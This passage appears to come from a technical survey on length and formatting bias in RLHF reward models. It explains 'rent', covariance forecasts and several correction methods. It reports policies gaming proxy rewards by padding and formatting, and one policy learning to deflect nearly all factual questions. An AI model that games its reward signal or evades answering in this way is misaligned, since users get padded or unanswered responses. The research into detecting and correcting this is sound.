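| Qwen, Qwen | 224 to 420 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 22% |
| Qwen, Llama | 218 to 847 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 30% |
| Llama, Qwen | 224 to 308 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 14% |
| Llama, Llama | 218 to 553 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 22% |

The token averages give only a rough idea of how much average log length grew. A one-line answer that becomes a paragraph raises that average much more than a long answer that gains a paragraph.

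The excess price of length is the proxy slope minus the gold slope. For the Qwen policies, the gold slope is about a third of the proxy slope. For the Llama policies, longer responses had lower gold reward, so the gold reward supports none of the proxy slope. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the Qwen policies lengthen responses by elaborating and the Llama policies by padding.

Singhal and colleagues found that length accounted for nearly all of the reward gain on web questions. The shares reported here look small by comparison, but Singhal and colleagues measured a share of the whole reward gain, while rent excludes any part of that gain that the gold reward supports.

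Formatting's share of the excess rent depended much more on the reward model. To measure this share, Wang and colleagues deleted the formatting from each response, recorded how much the rent fell, and divided the average drop by the excess rent. With the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the excess rent for the Qwen policy and 8% for the Llama policy. With the Llama reward model, it never accounted for more than 4%, while lists of external resources accounted for about 5%.

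The length and formatting shares overlap, so adding 22% and 35% would count some rent twice. Length and all the deletable habits together account for at most about half of the excess rent, by the paper's estimate. The rest comes from the content of the responses.

### Why prices measured before training missed it

An audit of the starting policies would have found almost no excess price of length. On their responses, the proxy and gold rewards rose with log length at nearly the same rate, and for the Llama reward model the two slopes differed by 0.004. During training, that reward model's excess price was 0.10 with the Qwen policy and 0.21 with the Llama policy.

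The reward model's weights stayed the same, so the change came from the responses. A plausible explanation is that the starting policies' longer responses mostly had more content, which raised both rewards. Training then favored whatever raised the proxy score, and the extra length began to come with things that raised the gold reward less.

Formatting's share of excess rent in the Qwen–Qwen pairing shows the same shift, rising from −20% after 100 steps to 35% by step 600. The share was negative at step 100 because the gold model rewarded the formatting more than the proxy did. Best-of-n sampling from the starting policy produced no formatting rent, even with 256 samples per prompt, because it can select only from what that policy already writes.

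Prices for content could also mislead. Wang and colleagues asked the policies about some 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist. Training reduced the share of the Llama policy's answers with invented details from 95% to 30%, even though the Llama reward model, scoring the starting policy's answers, had rated invented details 0.56 standard deviations above an honest admission of uncertainty. That price compared only two kinds of answer, and the policy learned to give a third, explaining how one might look the answer up. It came to do this even for ordinary factual questions, 98% of which it left unanswered.

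### Deriving a forecast from covariance

The forecasting paper starts from a policy that is already in training and a change to its reward model. Let Δr(x, y) be the new score of a response minus its old score. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for the new reward is the best policy for the old one, reweighted:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) exp(κ Δr(x, y)), with κ = 1/β.

The new average of an attribute f is therefore

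E_new[f] = E_old[f exp(κΔr)] / E_old[exp(κΔr)].

For a small change, exp(κΔr) is close to 1 + κΔr. Substituting this and dropping the terms in κ² leaves

E_new[f] − E_old[f] ≈ κ Cov(f, Δr).

Wang and colleagues compute the covariance within each prompt, because the reweighting happens separately for each prompt, and then average the covariances over prompts. An attribute should increase if responses with more of it also gain more reward from the change.

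The same algebra applies early in training, before the policy reaches its optimum. Each step then multiplies a response's probability by roughly exp(η × advantage), where η is the learning rate and the advantage is the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Here κ is about η times the number of steps, and β drops out.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact version for the move from the original policy to the optimum, in which the attribute's covariance is with the exponential of the reward. Exponentials give great weight to extreme scores, so under strong optimization a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction that the simple covariance predicts. They also prove a version for best-of-n sampling:

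E_best-of-n[f] − E[f] = n Cov(f, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where U is the share of the policy's responses to the prompt that score no higher than the given one.

An attribute can spread during training even when its price is zero, meaning that the reward doesn't directly favor it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) demonstrate this in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They gave a small model multiple-choice arithmetic problems with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. At equal correctness, following the suggestion brought no extra reward. But when the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, it ignored them.

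Soubki and colleagues track such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology (named after George Price). In this equation, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with the factor by which training multiplied each response's probability. The equation is exact, but one can compute that factor only after the training step, so they describe the equation as accounting, not a forecast. Wang and colleagues get a forecast by replacing that factor with the change in reward.

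### When covariance reduces to prices

Suppose the change in reward has the form of a hedonic regression:

Δr = b(x) + Σⱼ Δpⱼ fⱼ + Δe,

where Δpⱼ is the change in the price of attribute j. The prompt term b(x) drops out, and

Cov(fₖ, Δr) = Σⱼ Cov(fₖ, fⱼ) Δpⱼ + Cov(fₖ, Δe).

If the last term is zero, the price changes and the covariances between attributes are enough to make the forecast. An attribute can still change when its own price stays the same, if it covaries with an attribute whose price changed.

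The four answers used earlier to explain regression have 100 and 200 words without headings, and 200 and 400 words with four headings each. Suppose a policy produces each equally often, and an edit to the reward model adds 0.05 to the reward per heading. This change in reward has a covariance of 0.20 with the number of headings and 0.035 with log length. With a κ of 5, the average number of headings should rise by 1.0 and average log length by 0.17, which makes responses about 19% longer even though the edit did not change the price of length.

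The last term matters when the edit changes scores in ways that the price list doesn't cover. Suppose the new reward model also adds 0.10 to the 400-word answer, with or without its headings. Deleting headings would still give a price change of 0.05 per heading, so the forecast from prices stays at 0.17, but the covariance forecast rises to 0.26.

Whether this can happen depends on how the analyst estimates the prices. If the prices come from a within-prompt least-squares regression of Δr on all the attributes, including length, the remainder is uncorrelated with each attribute by construction, so the two forecasts are identical. The forecasting paper used prices from deletions, and length has no deletion price.

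### The factorial experiment

Wang and colleagues tested both forecasts by changing the prices of four attributes at once: headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. They retrained eight reward models, each with a different combination of high and low prices, covering half of the 16 possible combinations. They retrained a ninth, the placebo, in the same way but with labels that kept the old prices. They then took six versions of the Qwen policy that had each been trained for 600 steps and trained each version for 200 more steps against each of the nine reward models separately, for a total of 54 runs.

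Before the first run, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting point, scored them with all the reward models, and finalized the forecasts. They excluded two of the eight altered reward models under a rule set in advance, because responses under those two had grown until 48% and 30%, respectively, hit the length limit.

Both forecasts predicted the correct direction for all 20 changes in the four priced attributes where the covariance forecast had the same sign at every starting point. They differed in how well they predicted the size of the changes in the three main attributes. The table shows the share of the response that each forecast explained, after fitting one value of κ per attribute.

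| Attribute | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The covariance forecast beats the price forecast almost only on length. For two reward models that lowered the price of headings, the price forecast for length had the wrong sign. Longer responses tend to have more headings, so a lower price for headings should have made responses shorter. For one of these models, which also lowered the prices of list markers and summaries, the price forecast was that responses would shrink by 0.47 standard deviations, but they grew by 1.28. The covariance forecast was growth of 0.62, which has the right sign but is about half the actual growth.

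One reason is that retraining changed more than the intended prices. Under one of the altered models, deleting an ordinary sentence lowered the score by 0.45 standard deviations more than under the placebo, although the training data included pairs meant to keep the price of content steady. When Wang and colleagues added the change in the price of content to both forecasts, the share explained by the price forecast rose from 50% to 73%, while the share explained by the covariance forecast stayed at 82%. Much of the gap between the forecasts therefore came from an omitted characteristic, which the covariance forecast already included without anyone having to specify it.

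Across the four priced attributes, excluding length and using a single κ, the price forecast did better than covariance, explaining 69% against 38%. The difference came from resource lists, which appeared in 3% of responses and needed a much smaller κ than the other attributes. With a separate κ for each attribute, the two forecasts were close, at 81% and 75%. Prices therefore forecast about as well as covariance for attributes that one can delete cleanly.

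The fitted values of κ for the three main attributes were between 41 and 49, whereas the theoretical optimum at this β implies 200. At a κ of 45, the odds of a response with a 0.01-point advantage rise by a factor of about 1.6 over 200 steps, compared with a factor of seven at the optimum. Strengthening the KL penalty also restrained the policy less than predicted. In a separate set of runs, doubling β reduced the eventual change in formatting by about 27%, compared with 50% in theory, and made little difference in the first 30 steps.

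### Replacing the reward model with a better one

Developers replace a reward model more often than they adjust individual prices, so Wang and colleagues also tested three real upgrades in the forecasting paper. The original reward model was trained on 3,000 comparisons. Two replacements came from the same model family and were trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000. Wang and colleagues reused the values of κ from the factorial experiment, so they had no parameters left to fit.

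The covariance forecast explained 66% of the response at three starting points and correctly predicted all seven directions on which the starting points agreed. With κ refitted to these runs, covariance explained 77% of the response and prices explained 30%. The largest miss was under the Llama model, where headings increased by 3.5 times the forecast amount, though the predicted change was small.

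Responses became longer and more formatted under all three upgrades, but rent fell and gold reward rose. With the reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons, rent was 0.38 standard deviations lower by step 200 than in runs that kept the old reward model, and gold reward was 0.27 higher. An increase in length during training is therefore poor evidence that a new reward model rewards length too much.

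### How long the forecast holds

Rent and gold reward are also properties of a response, so the same formula can forecast them. Across the six altered reward models, Cov(rent, Δr) had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual change in rent over steps 20 to 30, but by steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77. A developer who chose an edit based on the forecast, or on a 30-step trial run, would have tended to choose one that did badly later.

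The forecasts for headings, lists and length were still accurate at that point, so the late rent came from another source. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran a hedonic regression of rent on five attributes and valued the changes in those attributes at the resulting prices. This predicted an average change in rent of −0.01, but actual rent had risen by 0.12. Nearly all of the rise came from a fall in gold reward.

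The reversal happened again with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that divides each reward by the spread of rewards for its prompt. It did not happen with the three upgrades. It was worst for reward models that lowered the price of headings. Policies trained on those models moved furthest from their starting point and removed two to three times as many headings as forecast. In a later test with equal price rises and cuts, policies again moved further after a cut, but gold reward did not fall as the distance grew, so the cause remains unclear.

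That later test also shows that the incentive can change during training. After 400 steps of training on a price cut meant to discourage formatting, the covariance between formatting and the change in reward had doubled under a strong KL penalty. Under a weaker penalty it had changed sign, so the price cut now encouraged formatting. Wang and colleagues recommend recomputing the covariance at checkpoints, which needs only new samples and scores.

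These results come from one policy with 1.7 billion parameters, and nearly all the reward models belonged to the same family. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives some reason to expect similar results at scale. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. To predict how behaviors would spread, its developers used how common each behavior was before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. A related equation, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in individual reward components across 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, against 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best of several attempts. Reflection AI used such forecasts to design changes that reduced unnecessary markdown. However, the report gives no comparable figure for length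 or formatting.

### Prices and incentives

For a single attribute such as length L, the covariance has a simple relation to regression:

Cov(L, r) = Var(L) × slope of reward on length alone.

The slope from regressing reward on length alone is a biased estimate of the price of length itself. In the earlier example of omitted quality, the true price was 0.40, but the slope was 0.80 because longer responses were also better. For forecasting training, however, 0.80 is the correct number, because the policy's responses will at first lengthen at the rate it implies. Half of that increase comes from the reward for quality.

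Subtracting 0.40 per unit of length from the reward removes exactly what the reward model assigns to length at equal quality. Responses will still grow, because the corrected reward still rises by 0.40 per unit of length when quality isn't held fixed. A developer who takes this growth as a sign of failure and subtracts 0.80 instead will stop it at first, but will also penalize the longer of two equally good responses. A policy can also respond to a length penalty by changing something else, such as how confident it sounds.

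The variance in the formula matters as much as the slope. A policy that never produces an attribute can't be rewarded for it, whatever the price. For example, Reflection AI wanted Beam to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the model rarely did so. The developers had to add examples to its earlier training before reinforcement learning could reinforce the behavior. The price also has no effect when every response has the attribute in equal measure.

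A price therefore describes how the reward model scores an attribute, while the incentive also depends on what the policy currently writes and what tends to accompany the attribute. Neither shows whether the attribute should be rewarded. In the three upgrades, the covariance correctly predicted longer responses, but showing that those responses were also better required a gold reward.

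## How methods for removing length from the reward work

To keep a reward model from over-rewarding length, a developer can change its scores, training objective, training data or internal activations. The developer can also leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns from it. Most of these methods measure length exactly but don't measure quality, so they have to assume something about how length and quality are related.

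The earlier example of omitted quality tests those assumptions. In it, each unit of length adds 0.40 to the reward at equal quality, but a regression on length alone gives 0.80 because quality also rises by 0.50. If extra words are worth nothing at equal quality, the right correction subtracts 0.40 per unit of length. The corrected reward then depends only on quality, but its correlation with length is still 0.50 because longer answers tend to be better. A method that reduces this correlation to zero also removes reward that longer answers earn through higher quality.

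### Subtracting an estimated price

The simplest correction is a fixed penalty on length:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − α · length(y).

Researchers often set α to 0.001 per character, so that 1,000 extra characters lower the score by one point. The penalty assumes that the reward model inflates the score by the same amount for every character, whatever the length of the response. It would pass the test if α happened to equal that excess, but the method has no way to find the right value. A value that suits one reward model can be wrong for another whose scores have a different spread. When *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* used eight reward models to rank 184 language models, the same α made one ranking worse and had almost no effect on another.

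The paper's own method estimates the correction from the scores. Local regression gives b̂(ℓ), which is roughly the average score of responses of length ℓ, and the corrected score is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − b̂(length(y)).

This correction needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. But it makes the strong assumption that long and short responses have the same average true quality. In the example, b̂ has a slope of 0.80, so the corrected reward is 0.80 per unit of quality minus 0.40 per unit of length. An answer one unit longer than another scores higher only if its quality is more than 0.50 higher, which is the usual difference for one extra unit of length. The corrected score therefore measures how good an answer is for its length, so a typical long answer ties with a typical short one even though the long one is better.

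The paper evaluates 33 reward models on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. A fixed penalty followed by local regression raised the score by 3.11 points on average. Local regression alone reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, but it also lowered the scores of five models, by about a point at most. On this benchmark, then, the correction removed more error than deserved reward for most of the models. That could change on prompts where longer answers are usually better.

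Choosing DPO training pairs with the corrected rewards instead of the uncorrected ones also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, by about 9.5 points for a Llama policy and about 7 for a Gemma policy. But this measure predicts the judge's choices at equal length, so it can miss some of the harm when a correction removes useful detail.

The paper also notes that multiplying b̂ by a constant adjusts the strength of the correction. In the example, the right constant would be 0.5. In general, it should be the share of the reward model's slope on length that a gold reward doesn't support. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, that share was about two thirds for the Qwen policies and more than one for the Llama policies, because the gold reward for the Llama policies fell with length. No single constant would have suited both, even under the same reward model.

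The curve also pools responses to different prompts. Fein and colleagues point out that a correction can look successful on pooled data and still fail in best-of-n sampling, which compares only responses to the same prompt.

### Fitting the curve during training

Subtraction leaves the reward model itself as it was. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* instead retrains it, using the small network described earlier that predicts reward from length. If b̂ is that network's output, the reward model's training loss becomes

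L = L_BT + |ρ(r, b̂)|,

where L_BT is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and ρ is the correlation across the responses in a batch. The small network and the reward model take turns, each training for eight steps at a time, so that the curve keeps up as the reward model changes. The paper calls the method FiMi-RM.

In the first fitted curves, reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed per-token penalty set to match the steep part would keep subtracting from the reward even after extra length had stopped raising it.

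The second term of the loss is smallest when the reward is uncorrelated with the fitted length curve, so minimizing it favors the same overcorrection as local regression. The first term counteracts this because the reward model still has to predict people's choices, and people often choose the longer answer. The balance between these effects depends on the relative weight of the two terms, not on an estimate of what length is worth. The paper questions in its limitations section whether the true correlation between length and preference is zero, since people often want more detail.

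The table shows accuracy on a test set of about 5,000 pairs for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

People preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. FiMi-RM therefore lost about 200 correct choices in those pairs and gained about 185 in the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer.

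The paper argues that the lost accuracy had come from a shortcut, since a model that always chose the longer answer would be right on every pair in the middle column. That explains some of the loss, but these figures can't show how many of the 200 longer answers were preferred because they were better.

The trained policies are better evidence. After DPO with FiMi-RM's labels, the Qwen policy beat its starting model in 67.3% of comparisons, versus 61.7% with the ordinary reward model's labels, and its answers were about a third shorter. These are raw win rates from a judge that tends to favor longer answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain the improvement.

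### Separate outputs for length and quality

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs. Training makes one follow length and keeps the other, which is meant to capture quality, uncorrelated with length. The developer discards the length output before training the policy. When length and quality vary together, ODIN assigns the shared part to length. In the example, the length output would therefore take the full 0.80 per unit of length, and the quality output would have a penalty of 0.40 at equal quality, the same as under local regression.

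Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this overcorrects. Some questions call for a detailed explanation and others for a single fact, so a reward model that ignores length will accept answers that are too short for the first kind. They keep the length output and let the prompt decide how much it counts:

r(x, y) = r_q(x, y) + g(x) · r_ℓ(x, y).

Here r_q is the quality output, r_ℓ is the length output, and g(x) is a weight that a third output computes from the prompt alone. This weight corresponds to an interaction between the prompt and length in a hedonic regression. One term in the training loss trains the combined score to predict people's choices. Another term, |ρ(r_q, length)| − ρ(r_ℓ, length), separates the two outputs, and a third keeps their weight vectors at right angles.

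Bu and colleagues compared the three approaches on WebGPT's web questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The adaptive model restores part of the reward that ODIN removes. Policies trained on these models show a similar pattern. The average response had 198 tokens before reinforcement learning, 261 after training on the ordinary reward model, 206 with ODIN and 228 with the adaptive model. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers to the ordinary policy's in 37% of comparisons, preferred the ordinary policy's in 28%, and rated the rest as ties. ODIN's policy won 28% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%.

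The adaptive model does better than ODIN on the test of earned reward because it can reward length where longer answers tend to be better. But it learns g(x) from the same human choices that produced the length bias. If people mistake length for accuracy on medical questions, for example, g(x) will be high for those questions, and the model will restore unearned reward along with earned reward.

The experiments also provide less information about individual questions than the paper's terms suggest. Bu and colleagues call a question "length-sensitive" if the longer of its two answers won, and "length-neutral" if the shorter one did. A question that needs only a short answer therefore counts as length-sensitive if the longer answer is correct and the shorter one is wrong. Accuracy also did not improve in every test. The ordinary model was more accurate on technical questions from Stack (60.7%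 against 59.1%) and with each of two other base models.

### Training on pairs with matched length

A reward model learns to reward length from pairs in which the longer answer wins, so another approach is to change the pairs. The crudest version balances them until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each size of length difference. This discards evidence that longer answers are better along with evidence that people overvalue them. In experiments by Bu and colleagues, a policy trained this way wrote answers of only 125 tokens, much shorter than its answers before reinforcement learning.

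*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses rewritten responses instead. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A as A′, which is about the length of B, while trying to keep A's meaning. If the reward model now prefers B to A′, its preference has flipped. When more than half of the rewrites of A flip the preference, Kim and colleagues classify the original preference as length bias. They found this in 47% of 49,861 pairs, all chosen because the original label favored the longer answer.

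They then train on two kinds of pairs:

- B and A′, with B labeled better
- A and A″, with A labeled better, where A″ is a version of A with worse content and about the same length

In principle, this approach passes the test. Comparing A with A′ holds content fixed, so the result doesn't depend on whether longer answers are usually better. If A won because it contained more, and A′ keeps that content in fewer words, A′ should still win.

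Both the edits and the labels can introduce errors. Shortening a long answer to the length of a short one may remove useful detail, in which case B should win and the flip isn't evidence of bias. A classifier checked the rewrites for changes in meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of them. A flip can show that the reward model's preference depended on length, but not that B has better content. Yet the method labels B and A′ by the reward model's own choice at equal length, which can override a human who preferred A for good reason.

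Another problem with relying on pairs of equal length is that they don't teach a linear reward model to ignore length. An attribute that is the same in both responses drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so these pairs neither raise nor lower the weight on length. A neural network may behave differently, because training on these pairs changes features that also carry information about length. A direct way to teach a model that length adds no reward is to pair an answer with a padded copy and label them a tie.

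The reward model's results are hard to interpret. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which removes a strong preference for length but is still no better than guessing. Its average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, also close to chance. Even so, the policy trained on it did much better than the one trained on the original reward model. Its length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0%, and its raw win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.5%. Its answers were also 45% shorter.

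Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, train the reward model to distinguish people's content preferences from a prompt's length requirements. They had noticed that language models are sensitive to length when judging answers but often fail to follow explicit length instructions. Their augmented training data addresses both problems, and they report improvements across several models and datasets. An explicit requirement makes some reward for length clearly justified, since a 300-word answer is better than a 100-word one if the user asked for 300 words. Most prompts don't specify a length, though, and for those the reward model still has to separate useful detail from padding.

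### Removing length inside a trained model

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal representation of a response. Just before the final layer, this representation is a long list of numbers, or vector, h. They take the mathematics solutions described earlier, average h over the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over the concise correct ones, and scale the difference to length one. The result, p, is a direction that represents verbosity. They then remove that direction from every response:

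h′ = h − (p · h)p.

If the final layer is linear, so that r = w · h plus a constant, this is another subtraction from the reward:

r′ = r − (w · p)(p · h).

The first factor is the weight the model gives to verbosity, and the second is the amount of verbosity in the model's representation of the response. Unlike a penalty based on word count, the correction can be positive or negative. It lowers the scores of verbose answers if the model over-rewards verbosity and raises them if the model penalizes it. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa model. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalized verbose solutions, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

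Both sets of solutions answer the same questions correctly, so correctness should not be part of p. The edit therefore preserves the reward for correctness better than local regression does. But the verbose solutions also contained more explanation, and the edit will remove the reward for explanation to the extent that the model represents it along p. That may be a small loss on mathematics problems, but when people want an explanation, it could be most of what makes a longer answer better.

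The average accuracy of five reward models on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, but their five-point margin would not rule out a modest loss. They also tested best-of-n sampling with 64 answers per prompt. On mathematics problems, the share of chosen answers that were correct rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute within-prompt correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. They built new directions from AlpacaEval responses for those prompts, so the verbosity direction from mathematics may not be enough for open-ended questions.

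Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, work with individual neurons. For 500 RewardBench examples, they calculate the correlation between each neuron's activity and five features of the response: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations and fix their activity at its median, m*. The comparison between two responses becomes

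r(x, y₁; m*) − r(x, y₂; m*).

Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect, because it holds the mediator (the selected neurons) at the same value for both responses. The method, called CIRM, assumes that these neurons encode the unwanted features and little else. But a neuron that responds to the amount of explanation would also be correlated with length, and holding it constant would remove reward that the response had earned. The assumption has some support, since most of the selected neurons were in early layers, which may process surface features more than meaning.

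CIRM had little effect on the length preference of FsfairX, one of the two reward models tested. Without CIRM, FsfairX was correct on 95.1% of RewardBench pairs when the better answer was longer and on 77.9% when it was shorter. With CIRM, the figures were 95.3% and 78.0%. When FsfairX chose between sampled responses to build training data, it picked the longer one about 63% of the time with or without CIRM. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids the trade-off seen with other corrections. For this model, where tuning selected only 0.085% of the neurons, it may have done so by removing very little of the length preference.

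The effect was larger for the other model, GRM, where CIRM fixed 1.7% of the neurons. The share of choices favoring the longer response fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. A Llama policy trained on those choices had a length-controlled win rate of 41.9%, up from 37.5%, and a raw win rate of 50.1%, up from 47.5%. Its answers were about as long as before, so the gain probably came from better choices between answers of similar length, or from the other four features.

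### Changing how the policy learns

The last group of methods accepts the reward model's scores and adds a preference for brevity during reinforcement learning. Subtracting a penalty at this stage has a particular weakness, which is that the policy can collect the reward for brevity without answering well. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that with every penalty strength they tried, responses quickly became shorter and the task reward suffered. Their alternative, GR³, divides the reward by a factor that grows with length:

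R′ = R / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄).

Here ℓ is the response's length and ℓ̄ is the average length of responses sampled for the same prompt. With their α of 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A response with a reward near zero gains almost nothing by being short. Because the method compares lengths within a prompt, questions that need long answers don't incur a larger penalty than questions that need short ones.

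Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, with scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled the length of its answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With GR³, the score was 92.8 and the length was 1,178 tokens. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the same reward model had penalized verbose mathematics solutions. A reward model can evidently penalize one kind of wordiness and still lead a policy to write twice as much.

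GR³ does not distinguish useful length from useless length, so it can reverse a judgment of quality within a group of responses to one prompt. Weng and colleagues measured how often it changes the sign of the advantage, which is a response's reward minus the group's average. The sign determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. Averaged over three sources of reward, GR³ changed the sign of 11.7% of advantages, but only 0.3% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail. Sign changes are more common with graded rewards because these often differ by small amounts that a length factor can outweigh.

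Their own scheme calculates the advantage from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

A′ᵢ = Aᵢ + λhᵢ.

The bonus hᵢ lies between 0 and 1. It is positive only for a response that has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average for such responses. The strength λ is larger when the rewards of these responses are close together, so brevity counts most when they differ little in quality. The scheme never subtracts anything and never adds a bonus to a response with a negative advantage, so length cannot change the sign of an advantage.

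The table applies both methods to four invented responses to one prompt. It omits the step of dividing the advantages by their spread, which would not change their signs.

| Words | Reward | Advantage from quality | Advantage with GR³ | Advantage with the quality-first scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.80 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| 300 | 0.78 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| 100 | 0.60 | −0.09 | +0.02 | −0.09 |
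| 400 | 0.58 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Under GR³, training would encourage the weak 100-word response as much as the best one. As a safeguard, Li and colleagues require that a response with the group's highest reward and average length keep a positive advantage. This group meets that condition, but the condition doesn't prevent training from rewarding a short, poor response. The quality-first scheme still discourages that response and most strongly encourages the 300-word one, which is nearly as good as the longest and a third shorter.

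In the experiments described earlier, this scheme made responses about a third shorter than those from training on quality alone and kept 98% to 102% of the improvement in benchmark scores. At similar lengths, GR³ kept 75.5% of the improvement for Qwen3-4B and 70.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash. To check whether the reversed signs caused the difference, Weng and colleagues trained versions of GR³ that corrected only the affected advantages. These kept 80% to 87% of the improvement on Qwen3-4B, so the reversals explain part of the difference. The adjustable strength also matters, since the quality-first scheme kept only 82% with a constant λ.

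Of all these methods, the quality-first scheme is the least likely to remove earned reward, because a long response never loses any of its advantage. But it also preserves unearned reward, because it uses the reward model's score as its measure of quality, and that score includes any excess reward for length. If padding lifts a mediocre answer above the group's average, the answer gets a positive advantage, and training will make it more likely.

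## How the methods compare when they are tested

Nearly every paper that proposes a correction for length reports that its correction works better than the alternatives. These reports are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the experiments use different reward models, training data, policies and measures of success.

Even the simplest correction, a fixed penalty on length, has produced conflicting results. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, choosing DPO training pairs with penalized scores raised one Llama policy's length-controlled win rate from 41.0% to 48.4%, compared with 50.5% for local regression. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, a penalty lowered a Qwen policy's rate from 58.6% to 57.7%. The rates aren't comparable between the two papers because the first measured them against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and the second against answers from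 the policy's own starting model.

ODIN, the method with separate outputs for length and quality, has an even more mixed record. Its developers found that it beat ordinary reward models at the same response length. ODIN showed gains of up to about three points in the FiMi-RM experiments, but its policy lost slightly more comparisons than it won in the test by Bu and colleagues. Kim and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for ODIN against 19.0% for an ordinary reward model. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this ODIN policy did worse than the model it started from, which scored 17.0%, so the training run may have failed.

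### What each yardstick can miss

| Yardstick | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | Whether longer responses score higher | Whether they deserve to |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Whether a good response outscores several worse ones | How large the score differences are, and what a trained policy will write |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | The same for pairs, including some where style favors the worse response | The same |
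| Length-controlled win rate | A judge's predicted preference at equal length | The judge's other biases, and any remaining effect of length |
| Quality after best-of-n | The responses that the reward model selects | Habits that a policy acquires only in training |
| Quality after training | The responses that the trained policy writes | Attributes that nobody measured, and other starting policies |

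A successful correction can raise the correlation between reward and length, so the correlation alone can make it seem that length bias got worse. The reward model AllenAI-Llama-8B had penalized verbose but correct mathematics solutions. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction that represents verbosity, the model's accuracy on those solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, but its pooled correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 also rose, from 0.37 to 0.44.

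RewardBench 2 covers subjects such as safety, reasoning and chat. Its accuracy figure depends mainly on the order of the scores, although one part, called Ties, also depends on their size. Size matters in training because it changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. For the AllenAI model, the edit narrowed the average gap between the scores of good and bad responses from 2.81 points to 2.49. If the edit had only rescaled the scores, it would have had the same effect as making the KL penalty about 13% stronger.

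RM-Bench is more directly relevant to length because it includes pairs in which the worse response has the more appealing length or formatting. The top-ranked reward model at the benchmark's release was right 89.0% of the time when style favored the better response, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when style favored the worse one. The last figure is worse than guessing, which the model's 70.1% average doesn't show. A correction can also raise the last figure and lower the first by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged, so all three are worth reporting.

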